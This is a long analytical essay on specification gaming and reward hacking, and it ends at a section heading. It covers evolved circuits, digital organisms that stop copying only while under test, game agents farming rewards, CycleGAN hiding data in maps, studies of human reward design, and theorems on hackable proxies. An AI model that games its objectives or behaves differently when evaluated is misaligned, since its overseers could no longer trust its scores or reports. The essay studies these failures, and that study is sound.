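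A critical reader could have objected that the fitness function rewarded noise and sampled the signal for only 2 milliseconds. That is 50 cycles at the target frequency, so a wave could hold steady for the sample and drift right afterward. Probably nobody would have foreseen that the laboratory's computers might supply the wave. Bird and Layzell had designed the experiment to see whether evolution would exploit physical properties that engineers ignore, yet they still needed an oscilloscope and further analysis to identify this unintended solution.

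Box surfing, the Doom fireball trick and the radio are better evidence for the optimizer reading than the shields or flowers, because rereading the reward or consulting an expert would probably have missed all three. But testing under conditions closer to the real goal can catch an exploit that nobody predicted. A longer trial run exposes box surfing, playing the real Doom exposes the fireball trick, and a longer sample or a different room would have exposed the radio.

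### Which repairs held

The clearest series of repairs comes from digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves and compete for room. In research on high mutation rates that Claus Wilke and colleagues published in 2001, Charles Ofria wanted to study how organisms withstand harmful mutations, so he had to stop them from getting better at copying themselves. As Lehman and colleagues tell it, he had the system pause at every mutation, measure how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and delete it if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed flat for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them, so they passed the test and were not deleted.

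Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but the organisms kept improving. They now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, at random. In a simplified version, suppose an organism performs such a task with probability q each time. It passes the test with probability 1 − q and afterward benefits a fraction q of the time. The product q(1 − q) is largest at q = 1/2, so doing the task half the time is the best compromise. Lehman and colleagues also use one half to illustrate the trick.

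Ofria's last repair worked. He tracked copying rates along each line of descent and deleted any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors had. His earlier versions measured behavior in a test, which an organism could pass by behaving differently there. The last one measured copying in the population itself, so an organism could not benefit from copying faster without being detected.

Failed repairs often change the old proxy very little. Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump, at first scoring each one by the highest point its center of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored creatures by how far their initially lowest block rose above the ground. Creatures evolved into a heavy head on a long pole, toppled headfirst and swung the foot of the pole into the air, and some scored almost ten times higher without jumping. Both formulas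 measured the height of a body part, which a creature can raise through its shape as well as by jumping.

William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next results broke a different physical law.

Other repairs held, as far as anyone has reported. Some evolved neural networks were supposed to learn to tell food from poison, but they merely alternated between eating and not eating, because food and poison always appeared in turn. The trick stopped working when the researchers randomized the order. The tokamak team removed a few coils from a short list, and nothing in Riedmiller's account suggests further trouble. In these cases, a repair seems to last when it measures the real goal or removes the means of gaming the specification, and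 to fail when it forbids one observed trick. That pattern rests on about ten anecdotes, and Whidden's threshold doesn't fit it, because he kept the same proxy and the agent went on to explore.

"No further exploit" is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the account ends when the researcher stops looking. Punch's physicists gave up after the second violation, so nobody knows how many more there were. Baker and colleagues thought their hide-and-seek environment would probably not produce more than the six stages they saw, but they had already been wrong once about which stage was last. The hiders made part of the repair themselves by locking every box before they built a shelter, though teams of one or two often ran out of time to do this.

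The order of the two StarCraft exploits is uncertain. In one passage, Dharna and colleagues place the escape from the control zone after the patch for the shield exploit. Foerster's account, which they quote later, places it in the first experiments, before there was any reward for damage. Both exploits happened, but they can't count as a case of a patch followed by a new exploit.

### The argument from recurrence

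Dharna and colleagues base their conclusion that gaming belongs to no single algorithm on the creatures that scored by falling over and on two robots that moved largely without using their feet. In the first robot's case, an evolutionary method found that a six-legged robot could flip over and move quickly upside down. Later, Sumeet Batra and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find as many ways of walking as possible for a simulated humanoid. They dropped the usual rule that ends an attempt when the torso sinks too low. The robot immediately fell over and glided along on its hips, with its hands and torso in the air and its feet almost never on the ground. Batra and colleagues had thought moving with no foot contact was impossible.

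Similar cases occur in systems that have no agent and no game to exploit. CycleGAN, an image program, learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, with a score that penalized differences between the original photograph and the reconstruction. A map can't show all the detail in a photograph, so the program stored the missing detail in the map as a faint pattern that people can't see, and used it to rebuild the photograph.

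This breadth shows that gaming is not peculiar to reinforcement learning. Buggy simulators can't be the whole explanation either, because the evolved radio was a real circuit. It is harder to conclude that optimization is the cause, because every case also involved a person who chose a measure that was easier to obtain than the real goal. If optimization and a person's choice of measure are both present every time, agreement among the cases can't show which matters more.

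Specifiers in different laboratories also share habits. They reuse scores made for human players, leave out whatever their colleagues take for granted, and test for the solutions they would try themselves. These habits would produce similar exploits in unrelated projects even if gaming were entirely avoidable.

The recurrence of gaming is weak evidence for the optimizer reading, because shared human habits also make recurrence likely. Suppose someone considers the two readings equally likely, and expects recurrence with probability 0.95 if the optimizer reading is true and 0.85 if the specifier reading is true (both figures are invented). After learning that gaming recurs, she should give the optimizer reading a probability of 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85), or about 53 percent.

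The Doom controller comes closest to separating the two readings, because no person wrote the faulty rules. A defender of the specifier reading can still reply that Ha and Schmidhuber made a mistake by choosing to train it inside a model with unknown errors.

Recurrence over time is more telling than recurrence across methods, because it shows that people keep making mistakes others have already described. The StarCraft agents farmed shields three years after the boat race, and Whidden's agent got stuck seven years after the paper on noisy televisions. Individual researchers also ran into gaming more than once, so experience evidently did not prevent it. Samvelyan later worked on an automated search for prompts that make language models answer unsafely, and the search filled up with prompts that merely fooled the scoring program. Bowen Baker, first author of the hide-and-seek paper, also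 led a Minecraft project that had its own loophole.

The specifier reading can plausibly explain why familiar loopholes recur. In a research prototype, running the agent is often the easiest way to find loopholes, and a known mistake may waste only one training run. Whidden repaired his reward by changing a single number. People who reasonably take this shortcut will keep meeting familiar loopholes, so their record is weak evidence of how well a team could do if it had to avoid every one. The tokamak is the only case here where a mistake could have damaged expensive equipment, and its specification still had a loophole, although the specifiers were learning what the physicists knew as they worked.

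### Hindsight

The loopholes closed by a wall, a depth cue and a higher threshold were harder to foresee than such simple fixes suggest. Before a run, a designer faces a long list of things that might go wrong, most of which never do. Whidden could just as well have worried about menus, battles or dialogue boxes until he learned that the flowers were the problem.

This section's judgments about what a reader could have spotted have the same weakness, because they were made after the fact. A few recorded expectations help, such as Baker and colleagues' belief that locking the ramps would be the last stage, but the researchers also wrote these down after the surprise. A better check would be to give the original specification to people who haven't heard the story, ask them to list possible loopholes, and compare their list with what the optimizer found. None of the accounts mentions such a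 review. It would take fairly little effort for the less famous cases, and it could show that some "obvious" loopholes were not obvious, or that outsiders would have caught most of them in an afternoon.

Memory and selection, by contrast, tend to exaggerate surprise. Dharna and colleagues sent contributors a sample anecdote as a guide to the length, detail and "surprise factor" they wanted, so a researcher who had half expected the exploit had a weaker story to send. Details also change as people retell them. Accounts differ on whether the hiders who ran away forever always won or rarely did. Lehman and colleagues credit Ofria with the experiment on digital organisms, while Dharna and colleagues credit the whole team of the 2001 paper.

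### The runs that nobody recorded

Even accurate stories of gaming leave out the projects in which none occurred. A hundred anecdotes could come from 10,000 projects of which 1 percent had gaming, or from 200 projects of which half did. A careful team should expect gaming much more often in the second case, but it can't tell from the anecdotes alone which case is true.

The projects missing from the record don't all support the same reading. Some teams foresaw a loophole and closed it, which would support the specifier reading if anyone had written it down. Other teams left loopholes open that their optimizers never found, so their specifications looked better than they were. In other projects, the agent gamed the specification and nobody noticed. Foerster's team took the rising reward for progress until they watched the agents play, and Krcah's jumping scores looked like success until he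 looked at the creatures. A team that checked only the scores would have published a good result. The recorded cases therefore undercount specification gaming by an unknown amount, and the number of attempts is also unknown.

Reports of repairs have the same problem. People are much more likely to retell the story of a patch that led to a second, funnier exploit than of one that worked. Chains like Krcah's are therefore probably overrepresented, and they can't be used to estimate the probability that the next patch will fail.

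The accounts also describe optimizers much more precisely than specifiers. Baker and colleagues report that their default model had 1.6 million parameters and needed 132.3 million games, played over 34 hours, to reach the stage where hiders lock the ramps away. Training never reached that stage with the two smallest batch sizes they tried, so a weaker optimizer would have produced fewer strategies and no box surfing. Neither their paper nor the stories in Dharna and colleagues' collection give the hours people spent designing and checking the tasks, so the cases can't show how gaming falls as specifiers put in more effort.

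Some counts have a known denominator. Pan and colleagues, for example, found reward hacking in five of nine settings, although they built the flawed proxies by hand in order to study them. Anecdotes show what can happen and how. One clear case is enough to prove that expert teams sometimes miss a known type of loophole, or that a patch sometimes makes another exploit possible.

### The cases side by side

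"None reported" in the last column covers both repairs that ended the problem and accounts that simply stop.

| Case | Visible in the specification? | Type already known? | Patch | Another exploit afterward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft agents let shields regrow | Yes, to anyone who knew that Protoss shields recover | Yes, from the boat race | Patched, method not described | Uncertain, because accounts of the order conflict |
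| StarCraft agents leave the control zone | Only to someone who knew what the software did there | Partly: agents had exploited software flaws before | Changed boundary | Uncertain, for the same reason |
| Hiders run away forever | Yes | Probably, as an ordinary missing rule | Walls and a penalty for leaving | Yes: ramp removal and box surfing |
| Ramp removal and box surfing | Hardly: the rules were visible, their combined effect was not | Yes in general: simulator flaws | Hiders learned to lock all the boxes; no designer's patch described | None reported |
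| Gripper between camera and object | Partly: there was only one viewpoint | Yes in general: imperfect measurement | Visual cues for depth | None reported |
| Pokémon agent watches flowers | Yes, to anyone who remembered the animations | Yes, as the noisy-TV problem | Higher threshold for novelty | None reported |
| Controller exploits a learned model of Doom | No, apart from its access to the model's internal state | Partly: simulator flaws, but not in a learned model | None described | Not applicable |
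| Evolved "oscillator" picks up radio signals | Partly: the short sample and the reward for noise | Yes in general; the experiment was looking for unplanned physical effects | None described | Not applicable |
| Tokamak controller strains the coils | Only to the physicists | Yes: unstated expert knowledge | Coils removed from the available actions | None reported |
| Digital organisms stop copying during the test | Yes for the fixed inputs, hardly for the random behavior | Unclear | Random inputs, then tracking of each line of descent | Yes after the random inputs, none reported after the tracking |

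## How people write reward functions

Recorded cases of specification gaming start from an exploit and reveal little about how people wrote the specification. Two groups of researchers have studied reward design itself. One watched people write reward functions, and the other examined rewards that research teams had already published, whether or not any agent had exploited them. Their findings are the most direct support for the view that gaming is a property of the people who specify, because they show which mistakes people make and how many people make them.

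### Thirty people and four numbers

In a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise that a reward should tell the agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it. Few people seem to work that way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92 percent of whom had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained an agent, watched what it did and adjusted the reward.

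The researchers then asked 30 people to do this under observation. The participants came from four American research universities, and all had done research with reinforcement learning or passed an in-depth course on it. Most were PhD students, and seven were undergraduates. Each had an hour and received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

The task was a small game in which an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. At each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The true objective is just one point for each step, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. Participants wrote their rewards as four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also picked the learning algorithm and its settings.

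Booth and colleagues computed the best behavior under each submitted reward and compared it with the best behavior under the true objective. When food and water were in neighboring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right behavior. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did. The other 16 participants (53 percent) fully understood the task but wrote a reward that failed to describe it.

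One failed reward function gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty only, 0.3 for being hungry only and 1 for being neither. This ranking of the four situations looks sensible, but when the food is nine steps from the water, the worst case on the smaller of the study's two grids, the best policy is to drink forever and never eat, much as the boat in CoastRunners never finished the race. An agent that stays at the water earns 0.3 on every step without thirst. An agent that leaves to eat has only a 39 percent chance (0.9⁹) of reaching the food without becoming thirsty. Even if it does, it earns about 2.7 on the way there, 9 while it eats (thirst arrives after about nine steps on average) and −9 on the way back, an average of 0.1 per step.

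The mistake was common. In their comments, 83 percent of participants ranked the situations by how good they were, while only 30 percent mentioned that the agent would add the rewards up over time. Noticing the problem didn't always prevent it. One participant said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Yet the reward function that participant submitted gave 0.5 for exactly that situation, and it failed when food and water were far apart.

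The drop from 25 correct rewards to 14 fits the argument in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) that designers make sure a reward works in the scenarios they have in mind. The paper concludes that a learning system should treat the reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a complete statement of it. In the game, the program drew new places for food and water each time a participant trained an agent, and a third of the possible layouts were the hard kind, with food and water in opposite corners. Someone who trained four agents had about a 20 percent chance of never seeing a hard layout. For those participants, a few more training runs might have exposed the mistake.

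Of the 30 participants, 29 also added shaping rewards, which are hints such as points for not being thirsty, although all the available algorithms could learn from the one-line objective without them.

### Rewards that fit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, which here means that a reward works well with one learning algorithm or setting and badly with others. They took the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, and trained three standard algorithms on every reward these participants had tried. For 15 of the 22 (68 percent), a discarded reward beat the submitted one by a clear margin with at least one algorithm.

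The margin was 20,000 extra steps without hunger over 5,000 games, or four steps per 200-step game. That is fairly small, and every participant had three algorithms with which to exceed it, so the 68 percent may overstate the problem. In some cases, though, the gap was much larger. One participant discarded a reward that achieved 138,092 steps without hunger with one of the algorithms and submitted another that achieved 1,031.

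A larger computer experiment ranked rewards, which avoids having to choose a threshold. The researchers trained a simple algorithm on 5,196 different rewards and ranked them by how well the agents did at the true objective. Then they changed the discount factor, which sets how much less the algorithm values a reward for each step of delay, and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the rankings for factors of 0.99 and 0.8 was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agents trained on one of the rewards spent between 5,000 and 20,000 steps without hunger at a factor of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 at 0.8.

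An agent trained on an overfitted reward can do badly without finding any loophole, so overfitting doesn't always involve gaming. But it limits what a team can learn by trial and error. A team that adjusts a reward until an agent trained with one algorithm behaves well has learned rather little about what another algorithm would do with that reward.

The participants had an hour, a tiny game and little at stake. Some worked on a larger grid, which Booth and colleagues replaced after seeing people struggle. In the hard layout, 4 of 12 rewards written for that grid were correct, against 10 of 18 for the smaller one. No group got a full day, so we can't tell from the study how quickly such mistakes disappear with more effort.

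### Eight checks on rewards for self-driving cars

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars, nearly all in simulation or as early research. They studied ten closely, usually writing to the researchers for missing details, and devised eight checks that anyone can apply to a reward without training an agent. Failing any of the first four checks in the table means the reward has a problem, while failing any of the other four is only a warning.

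| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward encourage a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best behavior stays the same? | 13 of 19 papers used shaping, including 8 of the 10; none of those 8 discussed a guarantee |
| Order of preference | Does it rank a crash halfway above staying parked? | 7 of 9 did |
| Tolerance of risk | How many crashes would it accept? | 9 of 9 would accept more than a drunk teenager causes |
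| Learnable loopholes | Do trained agents show bad behavior that the reward encourages? | No blatant cases; one mild one |
| Missing outcomes | Does it leave out something that matters? | No count |
| Redundant outcomes | Does it count the same thing twice? | No count |
| Trial and error | Did the team adjust the reward to improve its agent? | 8 of the 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | Does the paper leave out part of the problem specification? | 9 of 10 did |

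The second check covers nine papers because the calculation was not possible for one reward. In an invented example of a reward that fails the check, a complete trip earns 100 points for progress and a crash subtracts 20. A car that crashes halfway gets 50 − 20 = 30 points, which is more than the zero points a parked car gets.

The third check is to calculate how likely success must be for driving to be as good as staying parked. Suppose that a successful trip earns a reward of 100, a failed one earns −C, and parking earns 0. Driving and parking are equally good when 100p = C(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so the number of successful trips per crash, p/(1 − p), equals C/100. With a crash penalty of 1,000, driving is therefore as good as parking at one crash for every ten successful trips. A designer who wants 10,000 successful trips per crash has to make the crash penalty 10,000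 times the reward for a trip. None of the nine reward functions came close to that. Under the most cautious one, driving would have been at least as good as parking for a driver who crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the ten papers was about a racing video game, so real road safety is the wrong standard for it.

The designers may have had a reason to be lenient. If the penalty for crashing is too large, an agent that still drives badly may learn to stay parked and so get no practice. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to the proper level as the agent improves. This takes more work and requires someone to specify that level.

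They also object to the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming", which they say blame the agent for correctly optimizing a flawed objective. They clearly place the fault with the specifier. Their evidence about gaming itself is weaker. A reward function that ranks crashing above parking still ranks arriving above crashing, so an agent that learns to drive well may never expose the flaw. The one loophole they identify was mild. A race car kept to the middle of the track because it was rewarded for doing so, and it missed the fastest line.

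### A game's score as the reward

Instead of writing a reward function, a specifier can use an existing one, such as a game's score. Dharna and colleagues explain that researchers like games for this because game makers refine their scoring and feedback over years to teach people complex skills, and because simulated games are inexpensive to run and often faster than real time. But a score that works for human players may guide a learning agent badly, because humans usually know what the game is about.

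NetHack is a text-based dungeon game where the player must go down through about 50 levels, fetch an amulet and get out again. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) presents software that connects learning agents to the game. One of its standard tasks uses the increase in score at each step as the reward. Early in the game, the score comes mostly from killing monsters and reaching deeper levels.

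A 2021 competition used this software. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, report that 483 people or teams registered and that no program came close to winning the game. The organizers knew the score was an imperfect measure, so they ranked entries by the number of games won and used the median score only to break ties. No entry won a game, so the median score decided the whole ranking.

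Ranking programs by median score rewards better play with weak characters. The type of character varied between attempts, and some types are much harder to play. Suppose five attempts score 500, 800, 1,000, 20,000 and 30,000. Doubling the best score leaves the median at 1,000, while raising the middle score to 1,500 increases the median by half. Several teams apparently kept their programs on the top levels of the dungeon, where the monsters are less dangerous. The clearest signs of this are in the entries that placed first and third among those using neural networks. Some programs also quit once they had scored enough, to save computing time.

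*Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) gives another reason why staying near the top can help a player. New monsters keep appearing there, so a patient player can keep gaining experience by fighting weak opponents. But a player who doesn't explore runs out of food and can starve. Hambro and colleagues found very high rates of death from hunger in the competition and think this strategy contributed to them.

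The contestants say they restricted play to the top levels intentionally, so in this case people did the gaming. They read the ranking rule, saw what it rewarded and built programs to match. The organizers had protected the score well against tampering by running the game and the score tracking separately from the contestants' code, but the weakness was in the ranking rule, which everyone could read. Exploiting a flaw like this doesn't require an unusual optimizer. The organizers accepted the flaw because winning, the measure they preferred, could not separate the entries.

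*BALROG* (2024), a collection of games for testing language models, replaces the score with a measure of progress. It uses records of human games to estimate the probability that a player who has reached a given dungeon level or experience level goes on to win, and gives the agent the higher of the two values. This measure is better because it relates to winning, but an agent may still get some credit for staying near the top and gaining experience levels by fighting weak monsters. *BALROG* could count only the dungeon level, but that would ignore players who prepare carefully before they go down.

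*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still trains agents on the change in score, but it also reports *BALROG*'s measure. This is a reasonable compromise because the score gives the agent frequent feedback, and the second measure can help researchers notice if the score goes up when the agent isn't making progress.

### A bonus that an agent cannot farm

When designers add hints to a reward, they can create a loophole that the original reward didn't have. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles and collected the bonus on the part of each lap that led toward the goal.

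A year later, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher the closer the state is to the goal. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, so a reward that arrives t steps later counts γᵗ times as much. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted bonuses add up to

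[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel. After T steps the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), whatever route the agent took. If the designer gives every final state a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't change because it doesn't choose where it starts. The same holds in a task that never ends, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because the first term shrinks to zero. Every policy's expected score therefore shifts by the same amount, and the policy that was best without the bonus is still best with it.

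Suppose an agent moves in a loop through three places with potentials 0, 1 and 2. With γ = 1, the bonuses for a lap are +1, +1 and −2, which sum to 0. If the designer rewards only progress and ignores the step back, as in the bicycle case, the agent earns 2 per lap and 100 over 50 laps. With γ = 0.9, the formula gives bonuses of 0.9, 0.8 and −2. After discounting, these become 0.9, 0.72 and −1.62, which again sum to 0.

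Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any bonus that cannot be written in this form changes the best behavior in some environment. So if a designer doesn't know the environment in full, no other kind of bonus is guaranteed to leave the best behavior unchanged.

The formula would have fixed the reward that made drinking forever the best policy in the food and water game. Instead of giving 0.3 on every step without thirst, the designer could have set the potential to 0.3 when the agent isn't thirsty and 0 when it is, and added the formula's bonus to the one-line objective. With γ = 1, quenching thirst would earn 0.3 once, becoming thirsty again would subtract 0.3, and sitting at the water would add nothing. The formula would also have stopped the StarCraft agents from farming shields, since they would have lost as much reward when a shield regrew as they had earned by shooting it down.

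So designers can rule out a whole class of loopholes without imagining any particular exploit. That supports the specifier reading's assumption that people can remove mistakes with reasonable effort, and it counts against the claim that gaming will persist however carefully people write a bonus. But the theorem covers only the bonus. In the boat race, the points that the agent farmed were the reward itself, so adding a safe bonus would have left circling as the best policy. The theorem also concerns the best policy, which an agent may never reach in training, and a badly chosen potential can still slow learning.

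People have been slow to use the 1999 formula for safe reward shaping. None of the eight closely studied driving papers with shaped rewards, the earliest from 2017, distinguished the true objective from the hints in its reward. Without that distinction, nobody can check whether the hints are safe. This history supports the specifier reading's claim that these loopholes were avoidable, but weakens its claim that they would fade once a remedy was available.

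### Do these habits cause gaming?

Bad habits in writing rewards could be widespread without being the main cause of gaming. Neither study compared how often agents game carefully written rewards with how often they game carelessly written ones. The survey figure can't replace that comparison. If 92 percent of all projects design rewards by trial and error, and the habit has no effect on gaming, then about 92 percent of the projects with gaming will still have used it.

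Trial and error may even prevent some gaming. Knox and colleagues suggest it explains why they saw no blatant loopholes in the driving papers, because a team whose car drove in circles would have noticed and changed the reward. They accept this kind of revision when designers learn something about what they want from watching the agent, but they object to adjusting the task itself until a particular agent does well at it. The two are hard to distinguish in practice, and readers can't tell which one happened if a paper reports only the final reward.

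Some true objectives are also reached too rarely for an agent to learn from them. If a task requires 20 correct moves in a row, with four choices each time, an agent that moves at random succeeds about once in a trillion (4²⁰) attempts, so a designer who adds hints isn't being careless.

This defense covers fewer cases than one might expect. Nearly everyone in the study by Booth and colleagues added hints to a task that didn't need them. When the researchers compared 107 rewards that participants had written, the one-line objective itself gave the best results with two of the four algorithms tested. Where hints are necessary, a designer can add them in the safe form. But that form requires a true reward to add them to, and for many real tasks nobody has managed to write one.

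Knox and colleagues tried to design parts of a good reward function for driving, starting with progress toward the destination. The obvious measure, the fraction of the route covered, gives the same average score of 0.5 to a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway and to one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Most people would much rather have the second taxi. A better measure would depend on why the passengers are traveling, since stopping short of the drugstore is worse for someone who needs urgent medicine than for someone who wants a snack. Although Knox and colleagues specialize in reward design and worked slowly on this one component, they left open how to measure progress.

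Some of the same researchers are now trying to make careful design easier. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose that designers list their goals and ask why each one matters until they reach the fundamental ones. Designers would then choose measurable outcomes for those goals and set the weights by asking people which of two invented trips they prefer. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes a way to measure how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences, and warns that the result can mislead if the stated preferences are wrong.

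Choosing the measurable outcomes is still difficult. To illustrate their method, Shi and Knox translate the goal of minimizing collisions into peak acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). These measures would detect a crash into a wall but could miss a collision with a cyclist, which may hardly slow a heavy car. Shi and Knox expect some proxies to be gameable and advise using several at once, so that an agent can satisfy all of them only by coming close to the real goal.

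## The same specification under a stronger optimizer

Reward functions and benchmarks often stay in use longer than the learning algorithms they were designed for, so a score that caused no trouble with one generation of agents may later be optimized by much stronger agents. Researchers can simulate this by strengthening the optimizer while keeping the specification fixed. The two strong readings differ on whether a well-tested specification would still work.

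The theoretical papers on this question all conclude that imperfect proxies are dangerous, but they prove different things. Some show only that the proxy and the true objective must disagree about some behavior. Others assume an optimizer that acts on the disagreement and work out the resulting damage.

### Proxies that can never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Joar Skalse and three colleagues ask when optimizing a proxy carries no risk at all. Write J₁(π) for the true reward that a policy π collects on average and J₂(π) for its proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

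J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

An optimizer that moved from π′ to π would raise its score and make the outcome worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for someone who values each clean room at 1. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worse for the owner. So a designer can sometimes leave details out safely, roughly when the omitted details together matter no more than any single detail the reward includes.

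This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, while another always cleans the attic and never the kitchen. The proxy scores the first 0.9 and the second 1, but the owner would score them 1.9 and 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one of them values all policies equally and so gives no guidance.

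The argument is simplest for agents that can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose a policy. Suppose two rewards never conflict and neither is constant. Take a policy that is best under both and one that is worst under both. If an agent follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise, its expected return rises linearly with λ under both rewards. Any policy π therefore matches the mixture with λ = α under the true reward and the mixture with λ = β under the proxy. If α and β differ, a mixture halfway between them does better than π under one reward and worse under the other, which is a conflict. So α and β are equal for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies the same way. A longer proof covers agents that can't toss a coin at the start but pick each action with fixed probabilities.

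The theorem still holds for the set of all policies within some small distance of the best proxy score, and for the set of all nearly deterministic policies. It fails for finite lists of policies. If at least two policies on such a list behave differently, there is a proxy that is unhackable, isn't constant, and doesn't just reproduce the true ranking. An environment with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, so the robot that couldn't randomize had a safe proxy available. This result guarantees that such a proxy exists but doesn't help a designer find it.

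The theorem shows that loopholes exist in a very weak sense. It doesn't mention the strength of the optimizer, and Skalse and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about the path that a search takes. A proxy that misranks two nearly identical policies by a thousandth of a point counts as hackable, just like the score in the boat race. The definition also counts policies that do badly on the proxy and brilliantly on the true objective, which is no cause for concern. They remark that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". In 2022 they noted that people who trained systems on learned rewards had usually managed to avoid reward hacking, with some care.

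Someone who holds the specifier reading can accept all of this. But the theorem does rule out a proxy that is safe against every conceivable optimizer, unless that proxy reproduces the true ranking. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers have to restrict the policies an agent can adopt, limit how hard it optimizes, or use methods that don't maximize a reward.

### Leaving something out

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020) studied a proxy that depends on only some of the features that matter to the true reward. According to Skalse and colleagues, they showed that optimizing such a proxy can push the true reward arbitrarily low if each additional unit of a feature adds less to the true reward than the last and requires giving up increasing amounts of the other features.

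A small invented example satisfies both conditions. The true value is log a + log b, where a and b are two qualities of a product, and the proxy is log a alone. Resources limit a² + b² to 10,000. Both qualities start at 10, which leaves most of the resources unused.

| Stage | a | b | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| Idle resources used up | 99.5 | 10 | 4.60 | 6.90 |
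| Most of b given up | just under 100 | 1 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Nearly all of b given up | just under 100 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.00 |

A weak optimizer that stops at the second row has greatly improved the product. A stronger one continues, because it can still raise the proxy a little by sacrificing the quality that the proxy ignores. Beyond that row, it raises a by only half a percent while the true value falls without limit. The specification is the same in every row, so this is a small example of the view that specification gaming is a property of optimizers.

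The paper shows that the search itself leads to the harm, not just that a bad policy exists. But it assumes that the optimizer keeps going for tiny gains and that the omitted quality competes with the specified ones for the same resources. If improving one also improved the others, as careful reasoning tends to improve both the accuracy and the clarity of an answer, the collapse need not occur.

Wang and Huang reach a milder conclusion from a model in economics. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that people who do several tasks at once, and whose pay depends on the tasks that are easy to measure, shift their effort away from the others. Wang and Huang put an AI agent in the worker's place. It divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, with diminishing returns in each. Dimension i has a true weight wᵢ, and the evaluation gives weight rᵢ to the dimensions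 it covers. The agent then behaves as if it were maximizing quality with the weights

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for covered dimensions, and (1 − λ)wᵢ for the others

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the score, rather than what the designer really values, drives the agent's behavior. The proof essentially combines two facts: the agent spreads its effort until an extra unit brings the same weighted gain in every dimension, and uncovered dimensions have the smallest weight relative to their true importance. Uncovered dimensions therefore get less effort than they should.

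Suppose that an answer has two equally valuable qualities with wᵢ = 1, that each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and that the evaluation covers only one, with weight 1. If λ is 0.5, the agent acts on weights of 1 and 0.5. The best split of effort is proportional to the squares of these weights, so the agent puts 80 percent of its effort into the covered quality and 20 percent into the other. Total quality is about 5 percent lower than with an even split. If λ is 0.9, the split is 99 to 1 and total quality is about 23 percent lower.

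If the agent has four times as much effort to spend, both qualities in this example double, and the loss remains 5 or 23 percent. The proof therefore establishes that the distortion persists, but a stronger agent is still better for its designer in absolute terms. Wang and Huang only conjecture that the true value can fall as capability rises, once an agent is capable enough to start producing work that its evaluators find harder to judge. They acknowledge that they have not completed this argument.

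Their theorem also takes the agent's response to the score as an axiom. They defend this by pointing out that alignment training would be useless if behavior did not respond to evaluation. That is fair, but the model makes the stronger assumption that the agent finds the best allocation of effort for its weights. The two strong readings disagree about whether a real search does this.

### More tools, more to check

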